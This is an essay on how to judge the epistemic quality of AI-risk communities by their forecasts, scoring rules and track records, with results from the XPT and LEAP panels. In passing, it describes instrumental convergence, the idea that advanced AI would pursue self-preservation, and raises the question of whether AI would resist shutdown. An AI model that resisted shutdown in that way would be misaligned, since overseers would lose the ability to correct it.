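# Measuring the epistemic quality of communities that debate AI risk

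## The communities, and what "epistemic quality" means

Informed people disagree so widely about how dangerous artificial intelligence is that some of them must be badly wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

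Most people cannot settle how dangerous AI is by studying the question themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. The people they choose among tend to belong to groups. An AI-risk community is a group of people who regularly discuss the dangers of AI with one another and share venues, sources or institutions. Its epistemic quality is how well its practices lead its members to true and well-supported beliefs. People disagree about whether anyone can measure that quality and compare communities by it.

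### Who argues about AI risk, and where

The AI safety community focuses mainly on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It grew from the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Many members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or through the rationalist movement, a loose network of people who want to reason better. Much of the debate takes place on three forums: LessWrong, the rationalists' general forum; the EA Forum, for effective altruists; and the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong for technical work. Researchers also post papers on the preprint server arXiv, often without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told the news outlet Transformer that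 even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for the field.

Money and friendship also tie this community together. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain from the criticism. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 70% of the effective altruists who responded called AI risk a top or near-top priority. Those who ranked it highly also tended to reject the idea that their movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics.

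The AI ethics community mainly studies existing harms, such as biased decisions, bad labour conditions and the concentration of power in a few firms. Its scholars draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics scholars tend to trace it to institutions and data that perpetuate old inequities. The two communities also publish differently. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 ethics papers from just two peer-reviewed conferences, FAccT and AIES, which both began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

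Most academic machine-learning researchers do not work on risk. They publish at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and outsiders learn what they think about danger mainly from surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 replies. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so comparisons between the professions are based on very few people.

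Forecasters share a method. They assign probabilities to whether events will happen by a given date and track their accuracy, usually in tournaments or on public prediction platforms. The best known are superforecasters, whom researchers selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Many have no special knowledge of AI.

The leaders of AI companies argue in interviews, essays, testimony to legislators, and the safety documents that their firms publish with new models. They have information that nobody else in the debate has, and a large financial stake in its outcome. Transformer accuses them of "safety-washing", or warning of catastrophe and then presenting their own firm as the one that can be trusted to build the technology first.

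Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk share a conclusion but little else. Field found one cluster of respondents who see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Some sceptical ethics scholars instead regard the subject as a distraction from harms that are already happening. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, and Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, urges the ethics and safety camps to join forces against them. A single score for "the sceptics" would average across groups that do not read one another's work.

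Memberships overlap a good deal. One person can work on safety at an AI company, present at NeurIPS, post on LessWrong and enter forecasting contests. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 419* reports on a contest with 2,975 participants that he ran through his blog, which many rationalists read. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of organisations whose papers represent AI safety includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and also the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the safety community's members as spread across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. The safety and ethics communities overlap less, at least in their publications. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that about four in five co-author ties stay within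 one community. Even so, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, call the division a false binary.

### Truth as the standard

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices by the true beliefs they produce. He called this approach "veritistic", meaning truth-oriented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) illustrates it with courts, where two trial procedures can be compared by how often each yields a correct verdict. A forum's voting system or a conference's peer review can likewise be judged by whether people who go through it end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones than they would have had otherwise.

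Truth alone is an incomplete standard, because people can be right by luck. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* describes someone who decides by coin toss whether it is raining and happens to be correct. Some philosophers therefore make justified or rational belief the goal. The definition of epistemic quality includes both standards. Both are needed for AI risk because few of the large predictions in this debate can be checked yet, so a lucky community and a careful one can have the same accuracy score for years.

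In *Experts* (2001), Goldman also defines an individual expert as someone who holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones in a field than the vast majority of people, and who can reach true answers to new questions. The expert must also meet some absolute threshold, since everyone else might know very little about the field, though Goldman admits that the height of this threshold is vague. By the same reasoning, a community could rank first among AI-risk communities and still not deserve much trust.

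He separates the primary questions of a subject, such as whether advanced AI would resist being shut down, from secondary questions about what researchers have argued and with what evidence. Field's results on instrumental convergence concern secondary knowledge. They show that many machine-learning researchers have not encountered the safety community's arguments, but not that those arguments are right. The safety researchers in the same survey knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning concepts.

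### The novice's problem

Goldman's essay is mainly about a novice who must choose between two rival experts but lacks the knowledge to judge their dispute directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot check the premises. At best, the novice can notice that one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other does not answer back. Goldman counts this as real but inconclusive evidence of greater expertise, and warns that skilled debaters can fake some of the signs.

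Counting heads has a different weakness, which Goldman demonstrates with probabilities. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. Their joint belief should multiply the novice's odds on H by

When X believes H and Y agrees, the strength of their combined evidence for H is the likelihood ratio [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees | X believes H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, H false)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y's agreement, given that X believes H.

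Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.4 if H were false. X's belief then doubles the odds of H. If Y reached the same view through independent work of equal quality, the odds double again, for a factor of four. But if Y just follows X, Y is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, so the factor stays at two, however many such followers X has. This matters for every group in the AI debate, because each has a few widely read figures and many people who learned the subject from them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

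Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI debate, company leaders are the obvious people to suspect of bias. But Goldman also notes that a whole research field may exaggerate its findings to attract funds, and that outsiders will struggle to detect this. Safety organisations depend on donors who already believe in the danger, and ethics scholars compete with them for public attention.

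Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only a specialist could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something about the subject. But nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction from AI this way and then use the result.

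Members of these communities have debated the problem among themselves. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Lewis argues that people should move their views towards "an idealized expert consensus", after working out which classes of expert are most relevant. This advice leaves open how to weigh the classes, the problem a measure of epistemic quality is supposed to solve.

### Beliefs, practices and texts

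Arguments about whether a community "reasons well" often slide between three things: what its members believe, how the community operates, and what it writes.

Researchers measure beliefs by asking people, and the results depend heavily on whom they reach. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard talk gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The gap cannot be attributed to profession alone, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

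Practices include how a forum admits members, whether members listen to critics, and what happens when someone finds a mistake. An observer can study these without knowing who is right about AI.

Texts are the easiest of the three to collect, but they can misrepresent the other two. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' drafts, mostly to check how they would look. Publications vetted this way are a poor guide to what a company's researchers think. The choice of which texts to collect can also distort the picture. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because they usually lack the necessary metadata, although they note that safety researchers often discuss their latest work on blogs.

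Any measure also has to be reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. A valid measure tracks what it is supposed to track. Counting the books in a house gives a steady number, but it is not a valid measure of how much the owner reads. Surveys in the AI debate can also be reliable without being valid. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Survey of AI safety* complained that its organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agree. Repeating the exercise might well produce the same answer, but by the commenter's estimate, the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

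### Why the question has become practical

Companies that train language models decide which text to include and which to repeat. Those choices can affect what a model tells its users about AI risk, so a developer who gives more weight to forum posts, conference papers or company essays favours one community over another, even if unintentionally. Governments face a similar choice when they appoint advisers and call witnesses. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* reports that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the safety community for solutions, and describes understanding that community's culture as crucial to evaluating its claims.

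People disagree about how to measure a community's epistemic quality. One proposal is to score its forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas that reward accurate probabilities. This works only if accuracy about next year's AI systems carries over to catastrophes that have never happened. Others would look at how readily members change their minds and correct their errors, which is useful only if public corrections reflect better thinking rather than good manners. Defenders of scholarly practice favor peer review, citation and openness to outsiders, while their critics reply that peer review is too slow for AI and that a whole respected field can be wrong. A newer idea is to score the arguments in the texts themselves, perhaps with a language model as the judge, but it is hard to separate good reasoning from a familiar style or a welcome conclusion. Opponents of any ranking doubt that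 the communities are distinct enough to score. They also point out that much of the disagreement is over which harms matter most, where no forecast or correction could show either side to be wrong.

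## The case for judging communities by their forecasts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next, which raised the question of what it meant to be an expert. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, begins his account of forecasting research with this puzzle. Tetlock went on to collect experts' predictions and check them, and that work led to the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters.

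Anyone choosing between AI-risk communities faces Tetlock's puzzle, and advocates of forecasting offer the same solution. A good forecast is public and dated, and it has a deadline. After the deadline, anyone can check the result, as with Goldman's eclipse, and the test is the same for a blogger as for a professor. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, the forecasting platform Metaculus complains that pundits' bold claims go viral and that pundits rarely have to answer for them. Advocates also argue that people can fit almost any theory of AI risk to events after they happen, but have less room for excuses if they wrote down a probability beforehand.

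They also argue that a good record is hard to fake, because the usual scoring formulas penalise exaggeration and false modesty alike.

### How the scoring works

Someone first writes a question that has a clear answer by a fixed date, such as "Will an AI system score at least 90% on this benchmark by 31 December, according to its public leaderboard?" Each forecaster gives a probability p between 0 and 1. After the deadline a judge records the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

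Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. The logarithmic score, written here so that lower is again better, is

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ [o × ln(p) + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.99% receive almost the same Brier penalty, 0.98 and just under 1.00. On the logarithmic score, the penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and the penalty for a forecast of exactly 100% is infinite. The choice of score therefore matters in a debate where some participants are nearly certain of catastrophe and others are nearly certain there will be none.

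Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. To see this for the Brier score, suppose someone believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. This incentive to be honest weakens when people care more about rank than score. In a contest with thousands of entrants, someone who wants only to finish first may do better by reporting forecasts more extreme than their beliefs and hoping to get lucky.

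A community could also now earn a good score by submitting a machine's probabilities, but that score would show little about what its members believe. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026, and that the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish the best agents from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the tournament rankings are public.

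Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. This can't be judged from a single day. It is also easy to be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, suppose three forecasters answer the same 200 questions, of which 100 resolve "yes".

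| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% on all 200 | 100 events happened | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Sharp | 90% on 100, 10% on 100 | 90 and 10 happened | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 95% on 100, 5% on 100 | 85 and 15 happened | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The vague forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score of the three. The sharp forecaster is just as well calibrated but can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, which lowers the score by 0.16. The overconfident forecaster is off by ten percentage points on every forecast and still scores much better than the vague one. A community of cautious people who commit to very little can therefore look well calibrated but be of little use to anyone making a decision.

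Scoring a community also requires deciding whether to average its members' scores or to score their average forecast. Suppose one member says 90%, another says 50%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. If the scorer first averages their forecasts to 70%, the community gets 0.09. Averaging forecasts first never produces a worse Brier score than averaging members' scores, and it produces a better one whenever members disagree. Metaculus uses this effect to make good forecasts. But epistemic quality is about what a community's practices do for its members, so the average of their scores is a better measure of it. If forecasts were averaged first, a community whose members err in opposite directions could score well while most of them believed something false.

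### When people answer different questions

Communities rarely forecast the same things. An AI ethics scholar might predict a court ruling on biased hiring software, and a safety researcher might predict a benchmark result. Their raw Brier scores are not comparable, because some questions are harder than others. In *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project on the prediction market Polymarket, forecasts of basketball games scored about 0.20 and forecasts of elections about 0.02 (lower is better). Single games are nearly as unpredictable as coin tosses, so even excellent forecasts of them score badly.

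The usual remedy is relative scoring. For each question, the scorer subtracts the Brier score of a common benchmark, such as the median forecast on a public platform that day, from the group's score, and averages the differences. Suppose one group forecasts only basketball and scores 0.19 where the crowd scored 0.20, while another forecasts only elections and scores 0.03 where the crowd scored 0.02. The second group looks far better on raw scores, but it did worse than the crowd by 0.01, while the first group beat the crowd by the same amount.

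The forecasts being compared must be made equally far in advance, since a forecast made the day before an event draws on more information than one made a year before. The crowd forecast used as the benchmark also needs to be about equally good on both sets of questions. If few people have thought hard about hiring software, the crowd is easier to beat on those questions. The cleanest solution is to have all the communities answer at least some of the same questions.

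### Which predictions count

The best-known attempt to judge a figure in the AI-risk debate by his track record shows how much the result depends on which predictions are chosen. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argued that people in effective altruism gave too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else and had developed many of its main arguments. But he said Yudkowsky had also made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career, including an early one that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that the two considerations at least cancelled out, so Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

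Garfinkel described the examples in his post as cherry-picked, and one reader on LessWrong asked why he had not chosen them fairly. He later explained that he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of the record, and picked the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main predictions behind Yudkowsky's work, then realised he could not defend that claim. He conceded that he had not given enough support for his conclusion about deference, but maintained that the examples showed a real bias towards drama and overconfidence.

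One AI researcher argued that most people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky's had never made a big claim, often because they had not had the early insights themselves. On this view, breaking new ground leads to a mixed record, and readers should adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that being an innovative thinker is different from having trustworthy probabilities. The table above gives the critic some support, since an overconfident forecaster can know much more than a vague one. But readers can't correct for overconfidence without knowing its size, and a handful of large claims is too few to measure it.

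Another commenter showed why the exact probabilities matter to anyone spending money. If AI is 99.99% certain to destroy humanity, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one of 10,000 possible futures, compared with one in two if the figure is 50%. A donor who defers to the wrong person could misjudge the value of that work by a factor of several thousand.

Garfinkel's critics could fairly ask how anyone else's predictions would look under the same scrutiny. Anyone who searches decades of a prolific writer's posts for bad predictions will find some, and the same is true of good ones. Yudkowsky has pointed to his own successes, including his early judgement that advanced AI would matter a great deal. Neither Garfinkel's list nor Yudkowsky's is a full track record, which would include all of a person's past predictions whose outcomes are known.

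Even when the sample of forecasters is fair, people can disagree about how to grade them. The blogger Dan Luu graded the predictions of professional futurists to learn which methods of prediction work over decades. He took the futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, which at least prevented him from choosing people he already knew to be wrong. But he refused to grade any prediction that something "may" happen, because no outcome could refute it. A reader pointed out that Luu criticised the futurists for being too certain after excluding the predictions in which they had expressed doubt.

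Luu still had a point. "May" can mean a probability of 5% or 60%. If the event does not happen, a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 60% forecast gets 0.36, so the score depends largely on which number the grader guesses. Dropping "may" predictions avoids this guesswork but makes cautious people look bolder than they were. Neither problem arises when forecasters state probabilities.

Luu also criticised a favourable assessment of the futurist Ray Kurzweil by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had relied on volunteers who graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". He took the results to mean that they had rated 12% of the predictions "true". Luu replied that this figure came from pooling all the grades, even though different volunteers had graded different predictions. When he averaged the grades for each prediction,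 only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

A LessWrong member then reanalysed the grades, excluding nine volunteers who had skipped many predictions. Three predictions counted as true if their average grade had to round to "true", six if their median grade had to be "true", and 14 if "true" only had to be their most common grade. Kurzweil's success rate thus varied from 3% to 13% depending only on how the grades were combined. For one prediction, about cochlear implants, "true" was the most common grade, but the average fell midway between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". The graders probably disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

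Software can now collect old predictions on a much larger scale, but these problems remain. HN Predictions, in *The Ledger*, extracted 14,035 predictions from Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, and graded the 5,807 that had come due. It found that 41% "came true cleanly". That figure is nearly uninterpretable as a track record for the community without stated probabilities. The members were very well calibrated if they thought each event about 40% likely, but badly overconfident if they thought each one nearly certain. The site credits the forum with predicting a fall in Bitcoin's price in November 2026 because someone had written that Bitcoin "will crash in 2026". It also credits a prediction of Anthropic's stock-market listing made only a week before the event.

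In *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026) describes a similar database that ranks public figures by both the accuracy and the number of their predictions. Tabarrok, an economist, was surprised to rank first in the world. He noted that Bryan Caplan, also an economist, had been more accurate but had made fewer predictions, and that some of what the software counted as predictions seemed to describe current events. Requiring a minimum number of predictions guards against lucky streaks, but it also rewards people who make many easy ones.

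Forecasting questions that are too easy or impossible don't measure skill. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) places the ideal question in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Nobody can name the American president 25 years ahead, so that question would make every expert look useless, while most people could see that North Korea was likelier than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. A community that writes its own questions can therefore raise or lower its score by changing their difficulty, even if its beliefs stay the same.

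Forecasters can also choose questions whose answers they control. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* examines the forecasts that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, attached to its grants. These include an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that an expert it trusted would think highly of the work after two years. Few organisations record their expectations, and staff can learn a lot about their own judgement from doing so. The results are weaker evidence for outsiders, because the funder or experts it picked decide the answers.

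Preregistration deals with most of these problems. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the organisers publish the questions, the deadlines, the sources that will be used to settle them, the scoring rule and the list of people whose forecasts will count for each community. They also say how they will handle unanswered questions and ambiguous results. Ideally the communities agree on the questions together, or an outsider draws them at random from a larger pool. Nobody can then build a case from the first examples that come to mind. However, earlier forecasts don't count, so a useful verdict may take years.

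Careful wording does not remove every ambiguity. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions, which human editors write and check. About 4% of the questions written by AI agents in their own system had to be annulled. Some questions fail because of outside events rather than wording. One of theirs had no answer because a government shutdown had stopped data collection.

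### How many questions it takes

A difference between two communities' scores may be due to luck. Suppose researchers give both communities the same questions and subtract one's Brier score from the other's on each question, and that the true average difference is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. That average is slightly larger than the gap between two leading models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, for which Bosse and colleagues measured Brier scores of 0.134 and 0.149.

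Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no real difference, and detects a real one 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's "power". These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which together make 2.80. The number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² = 7.84 × 56.25 = 441

With 441 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√441, or about 0.007, so a gap of 0.02 is 2.8 times the standard error. With only 100 questions, the test would detect the same gap about 27% of the time. If the true gap were 0.01, detecting it as reliably as with 441 questions and a gap of 0.02 would take 1,764 questions. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes to settle one question carefully. At that rate, settling 441 questions would take about 96 hours, not counting the time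 needed to write the questions and make the forecasts. That is feasible, but finding 441 questions about AI that are independent of one another would be harder.

Many questions about AI depend on the same few facts. If models improve quickly, benchmark scores, company revenues, chip sales and job losses may all exceed expectations. A community that expected rapid progress would then score better on most of the questions because of one correct judgement. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, and within each group the differences between the two communities' scores have a correlation of 0.2. The number of questions required then rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, from 441 to about 1,235.

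A weak correlation across all the questions is a bigger problem. If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.05, even an infinite number of questions provides no more information than 1/0.05, or 20, independent ones. More questions about the same AI boom would not raise that limit. The researchers would need questions from other periods or on unrelated subjects, which are less obviously relevant to AI. Small differences between communities over a year or two of AI news are therefore weak evidence, though a large difference that persists across topics and years should count for more.

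### What a million forecasts show

Large sets of resolved forecasts exist for crowds, though not for AI-risk communities. In October 2026, PNAS published *The knowability of the future*, in which Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 resolved forecasts. These came from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and from Metaculus, which collects forecasts without a market. They covered ten years, twelve subject areas, and horizons from a few hours to several years. According to the abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

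The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), adds that the crowds were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to appear. They stayed well calibrated, and their accuracy improved mainly because they got better at telling events that would happen from events that would not. In terms of the earlier example, they started out closer to the vague forecaster and moved towards the sharp one.

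This supports advocates of track records because it shows that large groups can give probabilities that match how often events happen across many subjects, and that anyone with the data can check. But the crowds erred consistently in some of the areas that matter most, overestimating the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimating those involving elections. Such errors can cancel out in an overall figure. If technology events forecast at 30% happened 20% of the time, and an equal number of election events forecast at 30% happened 40% of the time, the crowd would look perfectly calibrated at 30%.

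*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found a related pattern in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices stay too close to 50%. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75% happened about 89% of the time, while weather events at the same price happened about 69% of the time. Even with more than 200,000 Kalshi contracts, roughly half of the variation in calibration across subjects, time horizons and trade sizes was noise, after a cautious adjustment for contracts that depend on the same event.

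The mix of questions also limits what such results imply for AI risk. Sports, cryptocurrency and finance made up about 81% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data, and politics 3%. *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, published in Asterisk, puts sports at roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. One of Metaculus's most-cited questions, on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, has not resolved, so it cannot yet count towards anyone's record. A separate problem is whether skill on questions that resolve soon carries over to those that do not.

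The study compares subjects and platforms, and does not sort forecasters by AI-risk community. But its finding on technology complicates using these crowds as the benchmark in a relative score. If a crowd habitually overestimates the chance of technological events, a group with no knowledge of AI could beat it by slightly lowering each of the crowd's forecasts.

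## How each group's forecasts of AI have turned out

Few people have asked several of these groups the same questions about AI and then waited to see how their forecasts turned out. One attempt was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist.

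### Superforecasters and domain experts

AI progressed faster than either group expected. Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

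| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had been simple yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities would have earned a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The experts were closer but still off by years. They had expected Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

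The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A group that expects all technology to advance quickly will do well on AI questions and badly on these, even if it knows no more than other groups about either subject.

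The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have missed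 the AI results completely, so its good score must have come from the other subjects.

The XPT is therefore good evidence that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025, but weak evidence that either group forecasts better in general. The four AI results are related, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would. The published scores also do not separate safety researchers from other AI experts, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

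### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members for three years. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. Others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site mainly about geopolitics.

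These categories do not match the communities that debate AI risk. Only 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the panel is not a sample of their chief executives. The policy specialists include people from GovAI, which works on the risks of advanced AI, and from AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies. Averaging their forecasts hides any difference between the safety and ethics communities.

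Experts from different professions also made similar forecasts. When the organisers compared each pair of expert categories on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from the experts on 69% of forecasts and expected less progress on 26%. Economists and computer scientists gave nearly the same answers, so however these questions resolve, the results will show little about which profession deserves more trust.

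Many of LEAP's questions have deadlines in 2030 or 2040, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, discusses several of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself over 18 months. His finding that nearly everyone was too cautious helps to vindicate him. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, in an article that also appeared on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, though he does report his own misses.

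In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI system would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the panel's experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master the benchmark by the end of 2030.

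Forecasts of coding ability went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four previous leaders had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Each problem adds nearly seven percentage points to a score. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would mean eight of 15 problems solved.

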